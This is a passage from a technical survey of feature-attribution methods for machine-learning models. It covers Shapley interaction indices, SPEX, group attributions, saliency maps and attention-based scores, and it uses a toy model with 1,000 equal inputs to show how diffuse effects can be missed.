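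Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. By linear they mean that, in an additive model, a unit's score depends only on its own term. Integrated gradients qualifies, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that applies Shapley values to a model's input features. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline has at least some weight outside the small range that the user cares about.
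- The class of possible models is rich. For any behavior within that range, it must contain models that combine this behavior with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than a coin toss that ignores the model.

A small example shows why richness matters. Suppose a feature has a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1, and the user cares about values from 0.9 to 1.1. The first model outputs the feature's value. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls to 0.9 as the feature reaches 1.1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But between 0.9 and 1.1, increasing the feature raises the first model's output and lowers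 the second's. A class of only linear models would exclude the second model, and the score would determine the slope.

The theorem does not cover purely additive models like the one with 1,000 equal units, because their log-odds are linear and a unit that is either present or absent has no nearby values to ask about. It also does not cover direct logit attribution as long as the analyst holds the normalization fixed, because the method then splits a linear sum. The theorem therefore can't explain why analysts overlook a diffuse linear effect. It does apply to additive effects whose individual terms are nonlinear, since the counterexamples in its proof are sums of nonlinear functions, each of one feature.

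Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the worst case matters for networks trained on real data. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods based on behavior near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. For images, they tested pixels individually, so the results don't show whether the combined scores of many pixels would have been more informative.

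An input with a score near zero can still affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of the rules for admitting patients to cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on survival in the trial. But an input can score zero despite having a strong local effect if the output at the baseline happens to match the output at the current value. The inference fails for a simpler reason in a diffuse model, where the effects are small individually but large together.

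### Rankings of correlated features

A more recent result concerns rankings instead of individual scores. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens when engineers train the same kind of model repeatedly on features that are correlated with one another. They would like a ranking of the features to have three properties:

- It is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score.
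- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features without ties. This is unrelated to the axiom that scores add up.

According to the theorem, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for any two features in a correlated group, one model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. Caraker and colleagues call this condition the Rashomon property. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first. If it is also stable, it applies to both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that scores the other feature higher. A computer has checked this proof in the formal language Lean.

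The theorem depends almost entirely on its assumption, which Caraker and colleagues support with a symmetry argument. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a trained model produces an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged. This step doesn't require the features to be correlated, so it applies equally to many weak, interchangeable features, whose ranking would depend on small accidents of training.

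The paper has stronger evidence that such reversals occur than it has for its formulas about their size. On a standard breast-cancer dataset, retraining reversed the order of a correlated pair of features 48% of the time, and a survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them. For gradient boosting, which builds a predictor from a sequence of decision trees, an idealized formula predicts that one of two features with a correlation of 0.9 will score 5.26 times as high as the other. In simulations, the trees used one feature 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on tree depth. Caraker and colleagues treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

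They address this by averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where features are interchangeable, which reduced reversals to below 1%. This works for input features because "income" means the same thing in every model. A neuron has no fixed counterpart in a retrained network, so analysts can't average its scores this way. An auditor studying one deployed model doesn't need scores that are stable across retrained models, only a ranking that is faithful to that model.

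Caraker and colleagues describe an earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. That is a mistake, since SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem limits what a user can infer about nearby inputs from such scores.

### The case for a narrower question

Defenders of attribution can accept both theorems. Sarpong and Commey define attribution narrowly, as dividing a single prediction into contributions from its features. They separate this from the causal question of how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature, and they consider confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation. Disagreement between methods is less alarming on this view. They cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below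 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to different baselines and other assumptions.

The critics partly agree. Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values, and that the mistake is expecting one model's ranking to hold for others. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their task, then test it directly by running the model on altered inputs. They calculate that for ten features, if the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to a 5% change more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach doesn't scale to searching every combination of 1,000 units.

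The defense is sound for the model with 1,000 equal units, whose scores are an exact answer to the narrow question. The scores don't single out a few units to investigate because all the units contribute equally.

Completeness does help an analyst who adds scores together instead of ranking them. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score in total, while all other pairs contributed −3%. Such a sum can reveal an effect spread too thinly to appear in a list of top features. The researchers already knew the two groups from chemistry, but an analyst with 1,000 neurons of unknown function would first have to work out which scores belong together.

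## Shapley interactions and scores for groups

When an effect is spread across many units, each unit's score is too small to notice, so an analyst might score sets of units instead. Interaction indices score pairs or larger sets for what the units do jointly beyond what they do separately, so they do not add up the units' small separate contributions. Group attributions score several units as one, which can capture their combined effect if the analyst has suitable groups.

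### Second differences

Suppose the units in a set T are already present, and F is the model's output. The discrete second difference for units i and j is:

δᵢⱼ(T) = F(T ∪ {i, j}) − F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T ∪ {j}) + F(T)

It is positive if each unit adds more when the other is present, which researchers call synergy. It is negative if the two units overlap, and zero if neither affects what the other adds. Because the result depends on T, an index has to average over all the possible sets, and the main indices do this differently:

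- The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens put on an axiomatic footing, is unit i's Shapley value when j is always present minus its Shapley value when j is always absent. It preserves linearity and symmetry, gives no interactions to a unit that has no influence, and keeps the ordinary Shapley values as the scores of single units. Those values already add up to the whole effect, so the list is no longer complete once it includes pairs.
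- The Shapley–Taylor index restores completeness. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, define it for sets of up to a chosen size, called the order. At order two, a unit's own score is the change it makes when it joins an empty set, and the pairs share everything else.
- Faith-Shap also preserves completeness, along with linearity, symmetry and the rule for units without influence. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, choose the scores for units and pairs whose sums best match the model's output across all sets of units, using a weighted least-squares fit. They object that Shapley–Taylor loads all the higher-order effects onto the largest sets it scores.

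In the earlier example of four units that together raise the log-odds by 4, these indices tell apart the three cases that ordinary Shapley values cannot:

| Effect | Shapley interaction index, each pair | Shapley–Taylor, each unit / each pair | Faith-Shap, each unit / each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Redundant | −1.33 | 4 / −2 | 2.8 / −1.2 |
| Interacting | 1.33 | 0 / 0.67 | −0.8 / 1.2 |

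There are six pairs, so the Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap scores add up to 4 in every row. With the Shapley interaction index, the pair scores in the redundant case total −8, and the Shapley values they are added to already total 4. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that this lack of completeness can exaggerate interactions or give them misleading signs.

### Interactions in the model with 1,000 equal units

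On the log-odds scale, each of the 1,000 units adds 0.02 regardless of which other units are present. Every second difference is therefore zero, and so is every interaction score for pairs, triples and larger sets. An analyst looking for the model's strongest interactions would find none, even though the model gives its answer only when at least 751 units are present.

The model's choice, coded as 1 or 0, looks more promising because no unit can change it from the baseline alone. Let q be the number of units needed, here 751, and let t be the number of units in T. The second difference for any pair then depends only on t:

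- If t = q − 2, adding one unit of the pair is not enough and adding both is, so the second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.
- If t = q − 1, adding either unit is enough, so the second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.
- For any other t, the second difference is 0.

With n units, the Shapley interaction index for a pair is:

I(i, j) = Σ t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)! × δᵢⱼ(T)

The sum runs over every set T that excludes i and j. There are (n − 2)!/(t!(n − t − 2)!) such sets of size t, and multiplying this number by the weight in the formula gives 1/(n − 1), so every size from 0 to n − 2 has the same total weight. The +1 and the −1 therefore cancel for any q from 2 to n − 1, and the index is zero. The index is −1/(n − 1) when one unit is enough (q = 1) and 1/(n − 1) when all n are required (q = n).

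More generally, when the output depends only on how many units are present, the index equals the effect of the last unit to join minus the effect of the first, all divided by n − 1. On the probability scale, the last unit adds about 0.00013 and the first adds almost nothing, so the index is about 0.00000013.

The +1 and −1 do not cancel in the Shapley–Taylor index. At order two, the index gives all the sets of size t a total weight of 2(n − 1 − t)/(n(n − 1)), which falls slightly as t rises. The +1 therefore outweighs the −1 by 2/(n(n − 1)), or 1/499,500, the reciprocal of the number of pairs. No unit changes the choice on its own, so each unit scores zero and the pairs divide the whole effect equally.

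| Index | Log-odds, each unit | Log-odds, each pair | Choice, each unit | Choice, each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.02 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.000002 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.02 | 0 | −0.0005 | 0.000003 |

The Shapley–Taylor scores are correct and complete, but there are 500 times as many scores as units. Moving to order three would divide the same total among about 166 million triples. Estimating the scores by sampling is also impractical at this scale. In any random order of the units, 250 pairs score 1 and 249 score −1. After 1,000 orders, the standard error for a pair is about 0.001, 500 times its true score.

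Faith-Shap's pair scores carry some information about the threshold. They would be almost zero if the model needed 501 units, and they grow as the threshold moves toward either extreme. However, Faith-Shap gives every unit a negative individual score, even though every unit supports the answer, because the curve that best fits a late jump dips below zero before it rises. An analyst who read only the individual scores would wrongly conclude that all 1,000 units oppose the answer.

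Interaction indices help find sets of units whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Many small contributions that simply add up show no such difference on the scale where they add. On the choice scale, the threshold creates an interaction, but it involves every pair equally, so the indices can't single out any pair.

### SPEX: searching for a few strong interactions

Even when strong interactions exist, finding them by brute force takes too many runs of the model. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) provides a common way to approximate the indices above, but *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that it cannot handle more than about 20 input features. The SPEX method scales to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few units.

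SPEX represents the model's output as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for each possible set of units. A coefficient counts as positive when an even number of its units are masked and as negative when an odd number are. For 1,000 units there are 2 to the power of 1,000 coefficients, but the algorithm only has to find the large ones:

1. It generates masks from three random schemes. Each scheme sorts all the possible coefficients into 256 bins.
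2. It runs the model on every masked input and transforms the outputs, which gives the sum of the coefficients in each bin.
3. It looks for bins in which one coefficient dominates. Shifted versions of the masks flip the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that depends on which units it involves. A decoder for error-correcting codes, of the kind engineers use for noisy communication channels, identifies the units from the pattern.
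4. It subtracts each coefficient it finds from the bins of the other schemes. This can leave another coefficient alone in its bin, so the algorithm repeats the search until it finds nothing new.

The recovered coefficients form a simple substitute for the model, which an analyst can use to calculate any of the indices above. For an input of 974 to 1,992 words, the standard settings require running the model 43,008 times.

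Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of the variation in the model's output that the substitute explained across 10,000 new random masks. On film reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX averaged 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the best methods that score words separately. The advantage was larger on some shorter inputs, such as questions about 8 to 15 sentences of Wikipedia text, where SPEX reached 0.87 and the best methods using separate scores reached 0.38.

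The long reviews provide some evidence against a diffuse effect, because SPEX explained 71% of the variation with an average of only 82 coefficients. If more than 1,000 words had contributed equally and independently, 82 coefficients could have explained at most about 8%. The sentiment classifier in this test therefore relied on a fairly small number of words and combinations. The other 29% of the variation could still include many small effects, along with complex interactions that SPEX missed.

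A case study shows what an interaction can add to separate scores. Kang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model had to say whether it was true that "you should not pull the lever", and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". A follow-up paper, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reports that replacing "trolley" with synonyms made little difference, whereas replacing all four words nearly eliminated the error. This is good evidence for the interaction because the researchers tested it by changing the text.

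### ProxySPEX: using smaller interactions to find larger ones

Tens of thousands of runs take a lot of compute for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it adds a third assumption, that important interactions are hierarchical. For example, if three units interact strongly, pairs of those units should usually have large coefficients too.

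A test of this assumption ran SPEX on 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until its faithfulness exceeded 0.9. For each of the largest coefficients, the test removed one unit at a time from the corresponding set and checked whether the smaller set also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, it did more than 80% of the time. This supports the assumption for the interactions that SPEX can find, but SPEX looks for a few low-order interactions, so the test could not reveal a different kind of structure that SPEX had missed.

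ProxySPEX masks random subsets of the input, records the model's outputs, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict them. These trees split the data on one unit at a time, which suits interactions that build on smaller ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. In the two tasks where Butler and colleagues examined this, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a linear fit that sets many small coefficients to zero.

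The ProxySPEX paper also applies its method to attention heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experiment covered three layers at a time, or 96 heads, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions with 5,000 random subsets of those heads active. ProxySPEX then used the results to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the models it pruned were more accurate than models pruned with LASSO or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions accounted for little of the effect in the first three layers and much more in the last three.

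That difference between layers is hard to interpret because accuracy records only whether each answer is right or wrong, and this threshold can make additive contributions look like interactions. Running the same experiment on log-odds would show how much of the interaction remains.

### When the assumptions fail

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when no small set of coefficients dominates. The model with 1,000 equal units is such a case, even though its log-odds have no interactions. Each unit has a Fourier coefficient of 0.01, and the standard 256 bins would hold about four of these coefficients each. Only about 8% of the bins would contain exactly one, so the decoder would have few usable bins. An analyst could use more bins and more runs, but ordinary linear regression would work better, since 1,001 well-chosen runs determine a linear function exactly.

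Keeping only the largest coefficients causes a separate problem. If an analyst kept 200 of the 1,000 equal coefficients, the substitute would explain only 20% of the variation across random masks. The analyst could tell from this low faithfulness that the list was incomplete, but could not tell from a list of the top interactions alone.

Random masking can also miss the behavior entirely. A mask that keeps a random half of the 1,000 units almost never leaves the 751 the model needs, so an analyst who recorded the model's choices would see the same result every time. The analyst can avoid this problem by recording log-odds instead.

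ProxySPEX also has a weakness when interactions are not hierarchical. Butler and colleagues simulated a function with ten random interactions of five units each and no smaller ones. The boosted trees performed poorly on it because no single unit or pair indicated where to split. Both methods need fewer runs because they make assumptions about the model, and they may miss an effect that violates those assumptions.

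### Groups and the Sum-of-Parts theorem

Scoring several units as one group avoids searching for interactions. In the equal model, ten groups of 100 units would each score 2 on the log-odds scale, which is large enough to notice. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that separate scores must misdescribe certain functions that group scores can describe perfectly.

Their proof uses two tests that compare scores with the true function over every subset of its features:

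- The insertion error for a subset is the gap between the change in output when its features are added to an empty input and the total score of the groups that lie entirely inside the subset.
- The deletion error is the gap between the change in output when the subset is removed from the full input and the total score of the groups that contain at least one removed feature.

If every group contains a single feature, these become tests of separate scores. You et al. add up the errors over all subsets and use linear programming to find a lower bound on the total error of any set of separate scores.

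A hard case for deletion is a product of d features, each 0 or 1. When all the features equal 1, removing any of them lowers the output from 1 to 0. With two features, each score would have to equal 1, but the two scores would also have to add up to 1. No pair of scores can do both, and the smallest possible total error is 1. A single group containing both features, with a score of 1, gives zero error because every deletion affects the group.

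A single product is easy to describe under insertion, because scoring every feature zero is wrong only for the full set. For insertion, You et al. therefore use a sum of two overlapping products. They split the features into three equal parts, A, B and C, and add the product of all features in A and B to the product of all features in B and C. Two groups, A with B and B with C, describe this function without error. More generally, a polynomial whose terms involve m different sets of features needs at most m groups.

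You et al. calculated the minimum errors of separate scores for up to 20 features and fitted exponential curves to them. They conjecture that the exponential growth continues, although a summary on DebugML, their research group's site, includes it in a sketch of the theorem. The growth is also less alarming than it sounds because the error is summed over all subsets, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. In the insertion example with 18 features, scoring every feature zero produces a total error of 128 across 262,144 subsets, an average of less than 0.0005. Those scores still fail seriously when all the features are present, because they miss the entire output of 2.

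The theorem does not apply to a diffuse sum. You et al. describe the features in their hard cases as correlated, but their proofs rely on multiplication within the function, not on correlations in the data. For a purely additive function, separate scores for each feature pass every insertion and deletion test with zero error. The equal model's log-odds have 1,000 terms with one unit each, so the theorem's method would produce 1,000 groups of one unit each.

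Combining those units into a single group would make the errors worse. The group would score 20, but under the insertion rule that score counts only when all the members are present. With 999 units present, the scores would predict no change from the baseline, when the true change is 19.98. They would also predict a loss of 20 from deleting one unit, when the true loss is 0.02. A large group's score summarizes a diffuse effect well, but it is unreliable for predicting what happens when only some of the units are present.

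### Learning the groups

Sum-of-Parts is also the name of a method You and colleagues built to find groups automatically. An attention module proposes up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the input's features. An existing model, left unchanged, makes a prediction from each group alone. A second module weights these predictions and adds them up, so the final output is a sum of group contributions by construction.

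On ImageNet-S, a set of labeled photographs, the method had an error rate of 26.7%, the lowest of the 15 compared methods that predict from selected parts of the input. The original model's error rate was lower, at 9.7%. The method's groups also overlapped more with the labeled objects than the other methods' groups did. On maps of matter in the universe, its groups often matched structures that cosmologists recognize, such as large empty regions called voids.

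The rise in errors matters because Sum-of-Parts replaces the original model with a new one and explains the replacement. That is reasonable for an engineer who can deploy the new model. An auditor who wants to know why an existing model behaved as it did would still have to show that the two models behave the same way for the same reasons. The group size is also fixed, so no single group can represent an effect that needs more than 20% of the features.

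### How the partition changes the answer

When people choose the groups, they usually go by what the units mean. In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) recommend grouping features that describe the same characteristic, such as several counts of late payments in a credit application. They calculate a group Shapley value, which treats each group as one player. The related Owen value divides a group's score among its members by averaging each member's contribution over orders in which members of the same group join one after another.

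Adding up the Shapley values of the individual features in a group can give a different result from the group Shapley value. In one example, a credit model uses the number of payments less than three months late, the number more than three months late, and a third feature. An applicant has no payments of the first kind, but enough of the second to bring the predicted risk close to 1 on their own. The third feature is also enough on its own to do this. The two payment features then have a combined Shapley value of about 1/2. If the lender instead records the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late, the combined value rises to about 2/3, although the information and the predictions are the same. The group Shapley value is 1/2 in both versions.

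Group Shapley values still depend on how the analyst groups the units. Suppose an analyst divides the equal model into groups of 751 and 249 units and scores each group's contribution to the model's choice. The larger group is enough to produce the answer alone, so the groups score 1 and 0. If the analyst moves one unit from the larger group to the smaller one, leaving 750 and 250, neither group is enough alone and each scores 1/2. If the analyst scores contributions to the log-odds instead, the same move changes the scores only from 15.02 and 4.98 to 15 and 5.

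Using log-odds does not remove the problem when units oppose one another. In the earlier cancelling model, 600 units contribute 0.1 each and 400 contribute −0.1 each. If the analyst divides them into ten groups of 100 with the same mix of units, each group scores 2, as in the equal model. If the analyst separates supporting units from opposing ones, six groups score 10 and four score −10. The scores sum to 20 in both cases, but only the second grouping shows that some units oppose others.

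Grouping units by their estimated scores can produce high-scoring groups from noise alone. Suppose 1,000 units contribute nothing and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The 100 units with the highest estimates would have a combined estimated score of about 8.8, more than four times the true score of a group of 100 in the equal model. To avoid this, the analyst has to choose the groups with one set of estimates and score them with another.

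## Saliency maps and attention weights on many weak inputs

Adding up scores can reveal a diffuse effect, but people usually look at a picture of the scores instead, such as a saliency map. Some of the steps that turn scores into a picture discard the total.

### From gradients to a picture

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, describe how to make a saliency map for an image classifier:

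1. Calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel value.
2. Take absolute values, so that positive and negative gradients look alike. This gave clearer pictures for photographs, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign.
3. Cap the largest values, for example at the 99th percentile. A few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, and without a cap the map can be almost entirely black.
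4. Scale the values to the available range of brightness.

Maps made this way look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to about 50 copies of the image and averaging their maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses this technique, also with about 50 samples, and describes gradient maps as often dominated by noise. Some researchers also add a cut-off. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) highlight only the parts of a text that score above 20% of the highest score, plus some neighboring words.

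Smilkov and colleagues considered that the speckle in saliency maps might be accurate, with the network really relying on scattered pixels, but they thought it more likely that gradients fluctuate over tiny distances. As evidence, they showed that one pixel's gradient varied widely as they changed an image too slightly for a person to notice. However, they judged the smoothed maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. A correct map of an effect spread evenly across the whole image would fail that test.

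### A map of 1,000 equal inputs

In the model with 1,000 equal units, the gradient of the log-odds is 0.02 for every unit. Smoothing does not change these gradients, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Dividing the gradients by the largest one then makes every unit fully bright on the map. The map would look the same if each unit contributed 0.00002, for a total of 0.02 instead of 20.

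Real gradients fluctuate, so suppose each one has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.005, a quarter of the true value. The table shows the typical result, with brightness ranging from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Steps | Dimmest unit | Average unit | Brightest unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the largest value | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Cap at the 99th percentile, then divide by the cap | 0.12 | 0.63 | 1 |
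| Stretch so that the smallest value is 0 and the largest is 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Average 50 copies, then divide by the largest value | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Average 50 copies, then stretch | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

An averaged map looks nearly flat if the analyst divides it by its largest value. Stretching it to the full range of brightness brings the peaks back, because this magnifies even the smallest errors. If the analyst applies a strict cut-off to the unaveraged map, hiding everything below 80% of the maximum, about 40 units remain visible. They look like a small set of important inputs, but they differ from the rest only because of errors, and together they contribute about 0.8 of the total of 20.

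A single large unit creates a different problem. In the earlier lopsided model, one unit contributes 10 and 1,000 others contribute 0.01 each. Dividing by the largest value gives the small units a brightness of 0.001, which a screen with 256 levels displays as black, so half of the total disappears. Capping values at the 99th percentile reduces the large unit to 0.01 and turns the whole map white. This makes the small units visible but hides that one unit contributes as much as all the others together. In the cancelling model, taking absolute values also produces a flat map, which hides that 400 of the 1,000 units oppose the answer.

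### Tests with random networks

In 2018, researchers began to ask whether saliency maps depend at all on what a network has learned. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that networks with random weights produced explanations similar to those of trained networks.

In *A Note about*, a reply to that workshop paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, like the baseline, so they score zero in any network. These shared zeros pushed the rank correlation between the maps close to 1. Taking absolute values also hid changes of sign. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. They also printed the sum of the scores under each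 map. This sum approached zero as they randomized more of the network. The maps could not show this because the scaling had removed the size of the scores.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the workshop paper and addressed this criticism. It introduced two tests that researchers still use:

- The model parameter test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after.
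- The data test trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed the parameter test, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, failed. Its maps barely changed when the weights were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero, but the shape of the object remained visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel value. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same test to a newer kind of image classifier.

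A method can pass these tests even when the peaks in its map are meaningless. For the 1,000 equal inputs with random errors, the peaks come from the errors alone. A network with random weights would produce an unrelated pattern, so the correlation would be close to zero and the method would pass. The sum of the scores would be more informative. It is 20 for the equal model, but if each weight had the same size and a random sign, it would typically be about 0.6 above or below zero.

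*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the concern about random networks to other methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper reproduces the effect with a randomly initialized BERT, a language model, on 300 film-review sentences. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted the label with some success.

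The paper acknowledges that a standard correction would remove the chance correlations. It considers the problem more serious when an effect exceeds chance but is no larger than a random network produces, and it recommends comparing each finding with randomized versions of the same network. Twenty versions are enough for a significance test at the 5% level.

Correcting for many tests can miss most of the contributors to a diffuse effect. Among 1,000 inputs that have no effect, about 50 will pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides that level by 1,000, so an estimate has to be about four times its standard error to pass. If 1,000 inputs each contribute 0.02 and the standard error is 0.01, only about 20 pass. The correction prevents false discoveries but misses about 980 real contributors, and the 20 that pass do so because errors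 have at least doubled their estimates.

### Attention weights and the vectors they multiply

An attention head gives each available token a weight, and the weights sum to one. The head also computes a value vector for each token, which carries the information the head can pass on from that token. Its output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its token's weight, so a token's direct contribution to an answer depends on both its weight and its value vector.

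If an attention head attends equally to 1,000 tokens, each gets a weight of 0.001, however much the head affects the answer. The weights don't satisfy completeness, because they sum to one even if the head has no effect on the answer. They are also never negative, so they can't show which tokens count against the answer.

A token can also have a large weight and contribute almost nothing. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and in many language models it is the first token of the text. In this invented example, the third column gives the change in log-odds that the value vector would cause with a weight of one:

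| Token | Weight | Effect at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Each of 1,000 others | 0.0005 | 40 | 0.02 |

The attention sink has 1,000 times the weight of any other token but contributes the least. In a map of the weights, the sink would be bright and the other 1,000 tokens, which together contribute 20, would barely show.

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that the weights correlated poorly with gradients and other measures of importance, and that they could often change the weights substantially with little effect on the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. They argued that a model's own weights can still be informative even if other weights give the same output.

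Many interchangeable inputs would produce Jain and Wallace's result. If 1,000 tokens all supply the same value vector, any weights that sum to one give the same output. Each token's weight is then arbitrary, even though the tokens together determine the output.

### Learning how much each head's attention matters

The current debate is less about whether attention explains anything than about which heads' weights predict the effect of removing text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaging the weights over all heads works for some models and fails badly for others. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head instead:

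1. Take 2,000 training examples, each consisting of a prompt and the model's response.
2. For each example, hide a random half of the tokens, on average, and record how the log-odds of the response change. Repeat this 32 times.
3. Score each token by multiplying its attention weight in every head by that head's coefficient and adding the results. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens predict the recorded changes as well as possible.

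The training takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half as long as a single run.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. It consistently beat gradients and average attention, and performed about as well as fitting a new linear model to each response, which takes at least 32 extra runs per response. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest also improved answers on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each depend on two passages hidden among irrelevant ones.

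AT2 was evaluated with two measures of accuracy, which treat a diffuse effect differently. The first is the drop in the response's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources. In the equal model, removing any five units lowers the log-odds by 0.1, so this measure can't distinguish a good method from a bad one. The second removes sources at random, adds up the scores of those that remain, and checks whether the sums rank the resulting probabilities correctly. In the equal model, scores with random errors of 25% would give a correlation of about 0.97. Keeping only the ten highest scores and setting the rest to zero would reduce it to about 0.1. AT2's success on the second measure is therefore better evidence that its scores also work for large groups of inputs.

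AT2 corrects for unhelpful heads but not for unhelpful value vectors, so a sink in the text under study still gets a high score if a useful head attends to it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that attention weights do not capture interactions between tokens, although this matters little for an effect that is a sum of separate contributions.

### One decisive example among 100

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, studied how models infer a task from examples in a prompt. Each prompt had 10, 50 or 100 examples, and in most of the tasks, all but one of them fitted two rules. For instance, turning "a a" into "a a a a" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number. The remaining example, such as three letters becoming five, showed which rule was correct. Because these tasks depended on one decisive example,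 success on them would not show that attribution copes well with many weak inputs.

The researchers added up the token scores in each example and checked whether the decisive example ranked among the top two. For the model Gemma-2-2B, gradient-based methods were about as accurate with 100 examples as with 10, or more accurate, even though the chance of guessing correctly fell from 20% to 2%. This is good evidence against the claim that attribution fails whenever a prompt has many parts.

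However, the tasks were designed to have a concentrated cause. Finding one decisive example among 100 is a different problem from explaining a choice to which all 100 contribute slightly. Ye and colleagues also found that no method worked well on three of the six tasks, and that gradient-based methods tended to do worse on larger models.

Removing examples one at a time generally worked best, but it often missed the decisive example. In a task where the rule was either to copy the letter in a certain position or to copy the odd one out, it ranked the decisive example in the top two only 58% of the time. Without that example, Gemma-2-2B almost always followed the position rule. When that rule was correct, removing the decisive example rarely changed the answer, so the example appeared unimportant.

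### Scoring sentences instead of tokens

Tokens can be grouped by sentence. If the 1,000 equal units are tokens in 50 sentences of 20 tokens each, every sentence contributes 0.4 to the log-odds. Adding up the token scores in each sentence also reduces the relative size of independent errors, from 25% of a token's contribution to about 6% of a sentence's.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system called MExGen. MExGen removes sentences from a document, measures how the model's summary or answer changes, and scores each sentence. It then divides only the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and scores those. For summaries by larger models, it divides the top quarter of the sentences. This takes far fewer model runs than scoring every word in a long document.

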